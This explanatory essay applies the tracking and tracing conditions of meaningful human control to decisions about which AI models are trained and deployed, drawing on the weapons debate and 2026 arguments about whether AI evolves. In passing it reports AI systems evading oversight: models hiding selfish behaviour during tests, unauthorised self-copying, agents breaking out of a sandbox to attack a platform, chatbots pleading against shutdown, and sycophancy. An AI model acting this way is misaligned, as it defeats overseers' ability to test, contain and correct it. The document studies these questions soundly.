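# Meaningful human control over which AI models are trained and deployed: the tracking and tracing conditions

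## What is meaningful human control, and what is an AI selection decision?

Meaningful human control is a concept from the ethics and regulation of autonomous machines. It means control over a system that makes people morally responsible for what the system does, which requires more than their presence while it runs. Campaigners coined the phrase for weapons that pick and attack targets on their own, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to civilian technology.

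A similar question arises earlier in the history of an AI system. Before customers use a model, people have decided to train it, chosen it over other versions and released it. Later they will give it more computing power or switch it off. A selection decision is a choice of this kind, which determines which AI models come into use or have successors. The selector is the person, body or procedure that makes it. The definition includes procedures because a company can let a script promote whichever version scores highest on a test, in which case no person makes that choice. The question is whether selectors meaningfully control these choices or only have the formal power to approve them. Research on weapons was not meant to answer this, but it developed most of the concepts needed to ask it properly.

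### Origins in the weapons debate

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in April 2013. A few weeks before, a defence minister had assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to a drone that fires based on its own sensors, and held that the step could be lawful. Article 36 replied that a human sets the limits of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control alone rules out very little. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator and the planners must have adequate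 information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the weapon's likely effects; a human must take a positive action to start the attack; and the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for an American defence think tank, credited Article 36 with its first use and described how it became a major theme in May 2014, when the states party to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre also warned that without a definition the phrase could end up as a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, had already noted that people were dropping the words "over individual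 attacks", which made it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. It urged everyone who used the term to say what should be controlled.

In November 2026, the convention's members agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, to be ready by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). In September, the expert group that did the preparatory work had affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But its final text no longer contained the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

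### Why a human in the loop is too little

The demand for control arose from the fear of a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Horowitz and Scharre describe how one could arise. A weapon meets every requirement of the laws of war when it works properly, but it malfunctions and strikes the wrong people. Humans developed, tested and deployed the weapon, but no human chose that target.

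A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act until a person approves. Many participants in the debate thought this remedy too weak. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the April 2016 UN meeting, Roff and Moyes started from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control "in a substantive sense".

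*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains how an operator with a working button can still lack control. It quotes from Horowitz and Scharre the image of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator may not know why the light is on, or may have no option except to press. He may also be able to steer one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. Even someone whose intentional action makes a real causal difference can lack control if he misunderstands what the machine can do or cannot respond properly under the circumstances. Making such a person legally liable would not help much. Criminal responsibility usually presupposes knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a conviction without them would be unfair and courts would find it hard to reach.

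Horowitz and Scharre think a person can have meaningful control without being close to the target. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and only sensors and computers to rely on. Writers disagreed about how close to the attack the human decision must come. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, required an operator who decides close to the moment of each attack. Roorda, writing on military targeting, thought that careful planning under NATO's procedures could be enough, even with no operator at the moment of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance and through machinery, but they don't assume that existing procedures will secure it, because a commander can follow every step and still not understand the weapon.

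That dispute matters for selection decisions because they always happen at a distance. The manager who approves a model's release takes part in none of the conversations that follow. If Asaro's rule held for every kind of system, no one could have meaningful control over an AI model by choosing it. If control can work at a distance, the remaining question is what the distant person must know and be able to do.

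### Guidance control and the two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action when they have what they called guidance control over it, meaning that the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, and accepts that he ought to go, but cannot leave the house lacks responsiveness to reasons. Victims of brainwashing may weigh reasons well, but they lack ownership because the reasons are someone else's. To own a mechanism, on this theory, people must believe, on suitable evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Someone who knowingly settles an important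 matter by tossing a coin has taken ownership of that method and cannot blame the coin afterwards.

Fischer and Ravizza's account was about individual minds. The two Delft philosophers extended it by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the requirements apply to the whole arrangement of operators, software and interfaces. They proposed two conditions and regard both as necessary for meaningful human control.

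Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts, however many layers of software stand between a person and the effects. The system responds to these if it would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this relation to a mercury thermometer, whose column moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Which reasons and facts a selection decision must respond to is a separate question.

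Under the tracing condition, what the system does must lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can understand what the system is capable of, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if one office has the expertise and another has the liability.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used for evil. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway for military advantage. She understands the weapon, and its behavior matches her intentions and reasons, so she is in control and therefore guilty. Meaningful human control determines whether someone is answerable for an outcome, good or bad.

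Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted their account to reach beyond the military and tried it out on automated driving. By 2021, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could cite applications to surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and content moderation, and they worked through a case of automated hiring themselves. All of these concern how a system behaves once people are using it. Applying the tracking and tracing conditions to the choice of which AI models get built and kept is a further step, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not take. UNIDIR's advice to name the object of control applies to this step, and the object here is the selection decision. The "system" that has to track reasons and be traceable to a person is then the whole arrangement that produces the decision, including the managers, committees, test scores and budget rules, and the model is its output.

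Control over a model's behaviour is different from control over which model is deployed. A user who can stop a chatbot mid-sentence has some control over its behaviour but none over which model will replace it next month. A release committee has some control over that replacement but can't step into the user's conversation.

### The life of one model

Companies divide up selection decisions in different ways, and outsiders see only part of how they do it. In an imaginary but ordinary case, a firm builds a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, and sells access to the model.

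The chain begins with the approval of a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model. Research leaders propose the run, and the chief executive or a few senior managers usually approve it because it ties up so much hardware and money. Large investors may have a say in the budget. This decision determines that there will be a new model and roughly how large it will be. The people making the decision cannot examine the model because it does not exist yet.

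Next, somebody must set the training objective, the score that training is meant to raise. For a language model, this is at first the accurate prediction of text, and later usually the approval of human raters or of another model that stands in for them. Researchers and engineers choose most of the objective, including the instructions that the raters follow. Senior management may set general aims, but the details determine which behaviours training reinforces. If raters tend to mark agreeable answers higher, training will favour flattery, which may become a trait, a lasting feature of the model's behaviour, even though nobody chose it.

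Training produces many saved versions of a model, and teams often run several variants in parallel. Research and engineering leads usually choose among them by comparing scores on standard tests and dropping the weaker ones. Scripts may do much of the early elimination. This stage probably eliminates more candidates than all the other stages combined, and senior staff see few of those eliminated.

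Before any customer sees a model, staff often use it internally to write code, sort data or check other models. A research or product manager can typically allow this without a formal launch, even though the model may from then on help shape the next one.

Public release is the step with the most paperwork. Large developers commonly have some form of release gate, a set of tests and approvals that a model must pass before deployment. Safety and security teams report their findings, lawyers and product managers add their views, and a senior committee or the chief executive decides. Governments may demand documents or tests, but they ordinarily do not choose the model. A firm can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies if it has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

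After release, models share a limited supply of chips. Infrastructure and finance managers continually decide how to divide it, mostly by following demand, and so determine which models serve millions of people and which become slow or scarce. Customers influence this decision more than any other in the chain, though no single customer makes it. Demand tends to drive retirement too, as a product manager sets a date once an old model's remaining users no longer justify the cost of running it.

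Research leads may use a retired model to build a successor, by training its weights further, training a new model on its outputs, or having it grade the new model's answers. The successor can inherit traits this way. People disagree about whether this makes humans the breeders of AI systems or leaves room for evolution that no one steers.

The most visible approvals in this chain come near the start and at release, but much of the selection happens in between, by people whose names appear on no approval form. Article 36 argued that control stops being meaningful when one human decision covers several attacks that each need their own consideration. The group never discussed selecting AI models, but by the same reasoning, approving a training run cannot replace judging the version it produces, and approving a model for staff use cannot replace judging whether to release it. Among writers on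 weapons, Roff and Moyes come closest to this view. They argued that control at the moment of attack is not enough unless people also build it in during design, development and acquisition, and keep structures of accountability in place afterwards.

### The power to sign and the power to shape

Formal control is the recognised power to approve or refuse a selection decision, while substantive control is actually shaping, for one's own reasons, which models come into use. The two tend to get confused in the chain of selection decisions.

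Two head teachers sign the yearly order for mathematics textbooks. The first gets a form listing one title on the afternoon of the publisher's deadline and signs it. The second asked for sample chapters in the spring, questioned why the favoured book had so few exercises, and sent the list back once before signing. The order forms look identical, and both heads have formal control because neither school could have bought a book without their signature, but only the second has substantive control. In the first school, substantive control probably belongs to whichever teacher drew up the form, even though that teacher didn't sign it.

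Similar distinctions appear in the literature under other names. Liu and Xu (2025) review the field in *Human-controllable AI* and find no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control, but they insist that it is more than a right to operate the machine. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people's responsibility should match both their ability and their authority to control the system. The first head teacher has the authority but not the ability, while the teacher who wrote the form has the ability but not the authority. An executive who approves a release from a one-page summary may be in the first head's position, and an engineer who decides which versions reach the summary may be in the teacher's.

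To test whether the tracking and tracing conditions can tell substantive from formal control, we need cases that we can judge without mentioning either condition. If we defined substantive control as whatever satisfies the conditions, they would pass the test however badly they were drawn. A board that received the release papers after the model had gone on sale clearly had no substantive control over that release. A director who read a test report, stopped a launch that her colleagues wanted, and found it still stopped a month later had a good deal. If the conditions imply that the board had substantive control or that the director lacked it, the conditions are at fault.

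The separation is imperfect. The phrase "for reasons of one's own" already sounds rather like tracking, and someone who has learned the theory may read it into the cases. The verdicts should therefore rest on plain facts about when the papers arrived, what alternatives the selector had seen, and whether a refusal has ever held.

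## Is it enough that humans decide which AI systems are copied?

In the weapons debate, the promise that humans would always be in control ruled out very little. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers are having a parallel debate about whether AI systems evolve. Some of them hold that AI systems are more like farm animals than wild ones, because people decide which systems to copy, develop further or discard. The debate is mainly about what AI will become like, but it also matters for control. If human choice over copying were enough, every selection decision a person makes would be under meaningful human control, and the tracking and tracing conditions would be unnecessary.

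### Why AI development might be a case of natural selection

The argument took its current form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Hendrycks claimed that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intention. A cuckoo doesn't plan to exploit the birds that raise its chicks, and a chatbot that pleads with people not to turn it off may stay in use longer as a result, whether or not it feels anything.

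To show that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). In an appendix, Hendrycks follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in adding that a trait must be part of the reason its bearers spread, which excludes lucky accidents. These conditions don't require genes, as Hendrycks illustrates with web browsers. Chrome added features and gained users, rivals imitated it, and Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer.

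AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many different systems. Developers often build new models from old ones, and even when they start from scratch they reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before. Customers adopt some models and drop others, and competitors imitate the successful ones. Hendrycks notes that a model can succeed because it is useful or only because it appears useful.

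He also appeals to the Price equation, a formula that biologists use to describe how a trait becomes more or less common. In its usual form it reads:

change in the average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average w

Here z is how strongly each member of the population shows the trait, w is how many successors it leaves, and Δz is how far those successors differ from it. E is the average over the population, and the covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose a firm has four versions of a model, two that flatter users (z = 1) and two that do not (z = 0). Its developers build three successors from each flattering version and one from each of the others, and the successors inherit the trait unchanged. The average w is 2, the covariance is 0.5 and Δz is zero, so the share of flattering models rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from half to three quarters.

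The calculation doesn't depend on why the flattering versions had more successors. The result is 0.25 whether the firm wanted flattery, the firm wanted high user ratings and got flattery along with them, or the copies spread without anyone's consent.

Hendrycks's argument that bad traits will spread also depends on competition. He imagines that some companies instruct their AI agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones instruct theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous, and firms that want to keep up will adopt it. Over many generations, which for software could pass in minutes, deceptive and power-seeking systems would come to dominate. Hendrycks calls this scenario speculative and far from certain. His case that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI is much stronger, and his main critics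 accept it.

### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion that meeting them produces selfishness. They give the example of dogs, which met the conditions because they varied, resembled their parents, and left different numbers of puppies. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and over time dogs became meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich think selfish creatures come from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent picks the survivors.

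Boudry and Friederich define domestication as evolution in which humans control the reproduction of the evolving population. It comes in degrees. Many biologists regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, and animals that regain control of their reproduction go feral. For AI, reproduction depends on which systems people develop, select, approve and release. Boudry and Friederich describe it as "fully controlled by humans", which means that humans make every selection decision. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild.

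AI systems are domesticated if people control their reproduction, but whether they are safe depends on what those people want. If an army bred AI systems for lethality, the systems would be domesticated and extremely dangerous. Some breeders selected fighting dogs for viciousness, and such dogs occasionally turn on their owners.

Market competition may keep breeders from acting on what they want. Boudry and Friederich take this worry seriously and answer it with the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines, regulators set standards and accidents lead to expensive lawsuits. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition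 would erode its standards. These cases show that competition does not have to make a technology worse, but not that AI will follow the same path. Boudry and Friederich give some reasons why it may not. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to anticipate how it can fail, and its own engineers do not fully understand how it works.

Boudry and Friederich reply to the problem of opacity that breeders didn't understand what they were doing either. For most of history nobody knew what genes were, and people bred animals and crops by trial and error. Sometimes this went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. They conclude that this kind of ignorance does not make selection blind in the sense that favours selfishness. That seems right, but the potatoes also count against basing human control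 on domestication, because humans decided which potatoes to plant and still got a trait that none of them wanted.

### Choosing under pressure

Hendrycks anticipates the objection that people, not nature, do the selecting, and his appendix explains why he refuses to distinguish artificial from natural selection. People's ability to choose is often very limited, he writes, "despite the nominal power formally assigned to them". The managers who are supposedly in control have to compromise with competitors, and they pick whatever keeps them in business, which is often neither what they would ideally pick nor what would be safest. If someone breeds an AI system to be more competitive, he sees no harm in calling that natural selection, and on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

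He thinks artificial selection would be a weak tool even without rivals. A system that can tell when people are testing it can behave well during the test, so training against selfish behaviour may only teach it to hide that behaviour. After release, people may come to depend on a system so heavily that they can no longer select against it, much as nobody can now shut down the internet and build a more secure one from scratch.

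Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of his terms halfway through his argument. They are happy to let him call breeding natural selection, since that is a question about words. But his evidence that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes from wild animals, where selection is blind. He needs a further argument to extend that prediction to a population that people breed on purpose, and pointing to pressure on the breeders is not enough by itself.

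This objection succeeds against the prediction of selfishness, but it does not refute Hendrycks's remark about nominal power, which describes something very close to formal control. However, he compares actual choices with what people would ideally choose, and hardly anyone chooses under ideal conditions. A hospital that buys the best scanner within its budget would prefer a better one, but it has still made its own choice. If every constraint turned human choice into natural selection, no human institution would ever have controlled anything.

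Suppose two firms face the same commercial pressure and receive the same report that their new model gives dangerous medical advice. One firm delays the launch to repair the model, at some cost, and the other launches on schedule. By Hendrycks's standard, both firms are vehicles of natural selection, since neither is selling the model it would ideally have built. By Boudry and Friederich's standard, both models are domesticated, since people approved each of them. Neither standard distinguishes between the firms, although the difference in how they responded to the report is central to whether humans have meaningful control.

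### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, when the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. This is nearly the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich drew between domesticated and feral.

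The three scientists find the breeder scenario less reassuring, though. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that had no effect on the farmers' ability to control them, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control. The announcement warns that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever can get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The scientists therefore want reproduction to stay under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete".

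Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a blog post, that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. People have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the old ones. This is weak evidence about AI agents that can write code and act on the internet, because a chess program can only choose a move. Boudry's argument is stronger on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and his co-authors cite as a step towards an ecosystem. In this system, a program repeatedly rewrites its own code, and the versions that do well on coding tests become the parents of new ones. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests. He is right that this is not feral evolution, but the test scores then determine which versions become parents, without a person deciding.

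The PNAS article also argued that nobody is in charge of AI's reproduction as a whole. Once a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, customers and competitors can copy and alter them. A developer may select for docility, and a platform may later select for whatever keeps users hooked or slips past filters. According to the article, this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry disagrees, because having many breeders is different from having none. Medieval farmers had no central breeding programme, and their crops and dogs came from "countless individual (and often unconscious) decisions". If a platform breeds AI systems for addictiveness, he attributes the harm to human greed, as with tobacco companies and cigarettes.

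In July 2026 PNAS published a short commentary in which Boudry condensed these arguments and said that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. Their response, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), appeared with it. They invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage, and cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves without authorisation. They also repeated that breeding can go wrong even while humans control it, because people will have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

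Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes most of this last point. Dog breeders also judged by appearance and behaviour without knowing the underlying genetics, and he grants that the practice carries risks. He is more critical of the precautionary principle, which he blames for the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where excessive caution cost lives. Still, he endorses his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous and that people should prevent it, but they differ mainly over how near it is.

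Within two weeks of the exchange, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader who commented on Boudry's post saw this as the moment when the boundary between domesticated and feral collapsed. The attack was a grave loss of control over what running systems did, but OpenAI, not the agents, still decided which models to train and release. Human control over which models are reproduced therefore guarantees little about control over their behaviour.

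### Darwin's unconscious breeders

Boudry calls the choices of medieval breeders unconscious, a term he takes from Darwin. In *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026) trace how Darwin distinguished methodical from unconscious selection by breeders. In methodical selection, breeders choose animals or plants to achieve a particular result. In unconscious selection, they preserve traits that interest them and indirectly preserve others, and over generations the breed changes in ways they did not intend. Darwin suspected that unconscious selection had shaped domestic breeds more than methodical selection had.

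For example, if a farmer always breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs, the flock will gradually lose its broodiness, the urge to sit on a clutch until it hatches, because a hen stops laying while she sits. Eventually the hens will not hatch their own chicks. The farmer chose every parent, so the flock was domesticated in the strictest sense, but nobody wanted it to lose its broodiness.

Darwin also saw a limit on even careful breeders. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote in 1859 that "Man can act only on external and visible characters," whereas nature can act on every internal organ. This is the biologists' point about phenotypic evaluation. People who select AI models likewise work from test scores, ratings and samples of behaviour, so they also select whatever else tends to accompany a good score, even if no one notices it.

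Boudry observes that companies, regulators and consumers push AI systems to be helpful and cooperative, so much that the systems become annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic. He takes this as a sign that domestication works, since a sycophantic system is hardly tyrannical. But where raters favour agreeable answers, sycophancy spreads without anyone intending it, just as broodiness disappears in hens. In the example of the four model versions, the firm that wanted flattery practised methodical selection and the firm that wanted high ratings practised unconscious selection, but both ended up with the same population of models.

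Unconscious selection can become conscious. The farmer who notices that the hens no longer sit, buys an incubator and keeps breeding from the best layers has accepted the loss of broodiness. Before anyone at a company has connected its models' ratings with flattery, it would be harsh to accuse the developers of choosing it, though one might ask whether they should have looked. Once an internal report has shown the connection, continuing to promote models by their ratings is a decision about flattery. Managers who know what a score rewards can no more blame the score than Fischer and Ravizza's coin-tosser can blame the coin. The same people controlled reproduction at both stages, but their responsibility changed when they learned what they were selecting for.

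### What the question of reproduction settles

Boudry wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." The 2026 exchange was mostly about who controls reproduction, and the answer matters. If AI systems copied themselves and competed without supervision, no one could be held responsible for selecting a particular variant, and we could only ask who let the systems loose. If humans do control reproduction, we can examine the choices of the people who control it, and they can still stop a line of models that turns out badly.

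We can know that people decide which AI systems are copied without knowing what those people were responding to. The firm that repaired its model and the firm that launched on schedule had equal control over copying. Even a single authority with full control over copying could still choose by a misleading score, and its mistakes would then reach every system at once. Boudry similarly argues that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one bad type. Demanding central control is a sensible response to the danger of escape, but central control does not ensure good selection.

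Saying that humans decide also doesn't identify anyone in particular. Thousands of engineers, raters, managers and customers each contribute something to which systems are copied, and it may be that none of them understands the result. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson dislikes the evolutionary vocabulary partly for this reason. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that the power to engineer a system gives people a different kind of responsibility from any they have towards true evolution. Her warning is useful even if one keeps the biological terms for describing how traits spread. A population can change as the Price equation describes even when every step is somebody's decision, and calling the process evolution doesn't excuse the people who made those decisions.

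In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a contribution to the PNAS debate, the medical researchers Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They would check, among other things, whether an AI system can create new instances of itself and whether its changes persist from one version to the next. They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of the prompts, memories, tools and model mergers that went into each version, so that regulators can detect when a system is becoming able to evolve. These records could also show which human choices shaped a model, though a record of who approved a version does not prove that this person understood it.

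Control over reproduction thus does not settle what the selectors responded to, which the tracking condition covers, or who understood the choice and can answer for it, which the tracing condition covers. The firm that delayed its launch has some claim to have tracked the relevant reasons. But another company might have a manager who personally approves every release and always approves the version with the highest engagement score, whatever the safety reports contain. Because a human decides every release, this company's models are as domesticated as any could be. Yet a warning that a model was harming its users would have changed nothing, and the manager, who has never read a safety report, could not explain which traits selecting on that score had favored.

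## When does a selection decision track human reasons?

At the company whose manager always approves the version with the highest engagement score, the choice of model depends only on engagement. This falls short of the tracking condition, which requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the system must also respond to the relevant facts. They took the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is.

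### Nozick's account of knowledge

Nozick wanted to explain why a true belief backed by good evidence may still not be knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a tennis match. A viewer watches Federer come close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, then leaves the room. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serve a match point, switches off and concludes that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

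The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations*, an entry on the book in which Nozick presented his theory, gives four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails condition 3, which philosophers call sensitivity. Condition 4, called adherence, also covers slightly different circumstances in which p would still be true, so it is not redundant with the first two.

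Both are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in situations that may never arise. In ordinary logic, "if p is false, S does not believe it" is true whenever p is true. By that standard, a release committee that has only ever received safe models satisfies "if a model is unsafe, we do not believe it is safe", even if its members have never read a test report. On Nozick's reading, whether the committee satisfies the condition depends on what its members would have believed about an unsafe model.

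Sensitivity and adherence rule out opposite faults. A committee that considers every model safe meets adherence, because it would recognise any safe model as safe, but it fails sensitivity. A committee that considers every model dangerous meets sensitivity but fails adherence. Because each committee reaches the same conclusion about every model, its opinion gives no information about any particular one.

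### Following the facts and following the reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditionals to a person who learns about the world through a machine, such as a soldier who uses a detection system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the facts if it would report children when they are there and would not report them when they are not. But a weapon could detect the children correctly and fire anyway. The two philosophers therefore require a dual-tracking relation, in which the system must track both the facts and the moral reasons of the relevant people, and put those reasons into effect. If the supposed children turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commanders might have reason to change their plans, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

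A system that lacks either kind of tracking may still be efficient and even achieve worthy goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare it to a person acting under the influence of strong drugs or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour but without the rational control that makes people responsible.

The two requirements depend on each other, since people can apply their reasons only to the facts as they understand them. In a footnote, the philosophers describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank contains. It tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error but not for one that doesn't. Tests of AI models can have the same defect. Engineers who know that their honesty test overstates every model's honesty can allow for that, but an executive who takes the score at face value may release a model that is less honest than she believes.

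*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with drone swarms, divides tracking into two tasks. Designers must decide which moral reasons are relevant, and they must include sensors that can detect the facts those reasons concern. For people who select AI models, the sensors are tests, user complaints and colleagues who try to make the model misbehave. A firm that values honesty but cannot detect dishonesty in its models has completed only the first task.

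### Huskies, wolves and the wrong classifier

A machine can give good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an algorithm that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, so the algorithm had learned to detect snow and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the animal, it would have to recognise wolves against many different backgrounds without classifying huskies as wolves.

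In the original experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a bad classifier on purpose to find out whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the other two mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the 27 students still trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had led to the prediction, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

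Another experiment in the same paper came closer to a selection decision. It compared two versions of a program that sorted texts into Christian and atheist ones. The original version learned from online discussion groups, where clues such as message headers and authors' names gave the answer away. The cleaned version learned from the same texts after the researchers had removed many of these clues. On further texts from the discussion groups, the original was right 94.0 per cent of the time and the cleaned version 88.6 per cent. On pages from religious and atheist websites, which were a better guide to real use, the original was right only 57.3 per cent of the time and the cleaned version 69.0 per cent.

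Anyone who picked the program with the higher test score would therefore have deployed the worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts, to choose between the two. Each person saw a few texts and the words that had counted most in each program's answers, and with this information they were good at choosing the better program.

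A firm that selected by test score here would have been tracking message headers, just as the classifier tracked snow. Having a manager approve the winner would have helped only if the manager also saw what the score depended on. The explanations approximate a program's behaviour around a single case, and the programs were small by current standards, so we can't assume that selectors could tell as easily what a large language model relies on. But the experiment shows that selectors who want the better model and have the authority to choose it can still pick the worse one because the score misleads them.

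### How reliable is reliable enough?

No test of an AI model is right every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for imperfect and probabilistic systems, and they accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the world before it counts as tracking for a given purpose. They think a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. Similarly, a rough honesty test may be good enough for choosing a model that recommends films but not one that advises patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't give a figure, so selectors have to choose one. They should do so before they see the scores, because afterwards they could pick a threshold that their favourite passes.

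Changing the surroundings can also improve tracking. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gives it a separate lane. A firm that has not properly tested a model's medical answers could likewise restrict it to sorting invoices. If someone later connects the invoice model to a patient helpline, the restriction has ended and the earlier approval is no longer evidence about the risk. The firm could also improve the conditions under which the committee decides, by giving it more than one candidate or delivering the test reports a week earlier.

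### From weapons to the choice of a model

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts the tracking condition to scientific research. In Ratti's version, an instrument or method satisfies the condition if it responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept. A laboratory technique for copying DNA satisfies it when each step meets biologists' current benchmarks, but a neural network that uses an irrelevant marking to classify medical images as cancer or non-cancer does not. Ratti also treats control as a continuum, with more control as the conditions are more fully met, which suits selection decisions better than a simple yes or no.

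If the system is the whole arrangement that picks a model, the double requirement amounts to two questions. Would the arrangement have picked a different model if the selectors' reasons had been different? And would the selectors have noticed if the model's traits had been different?

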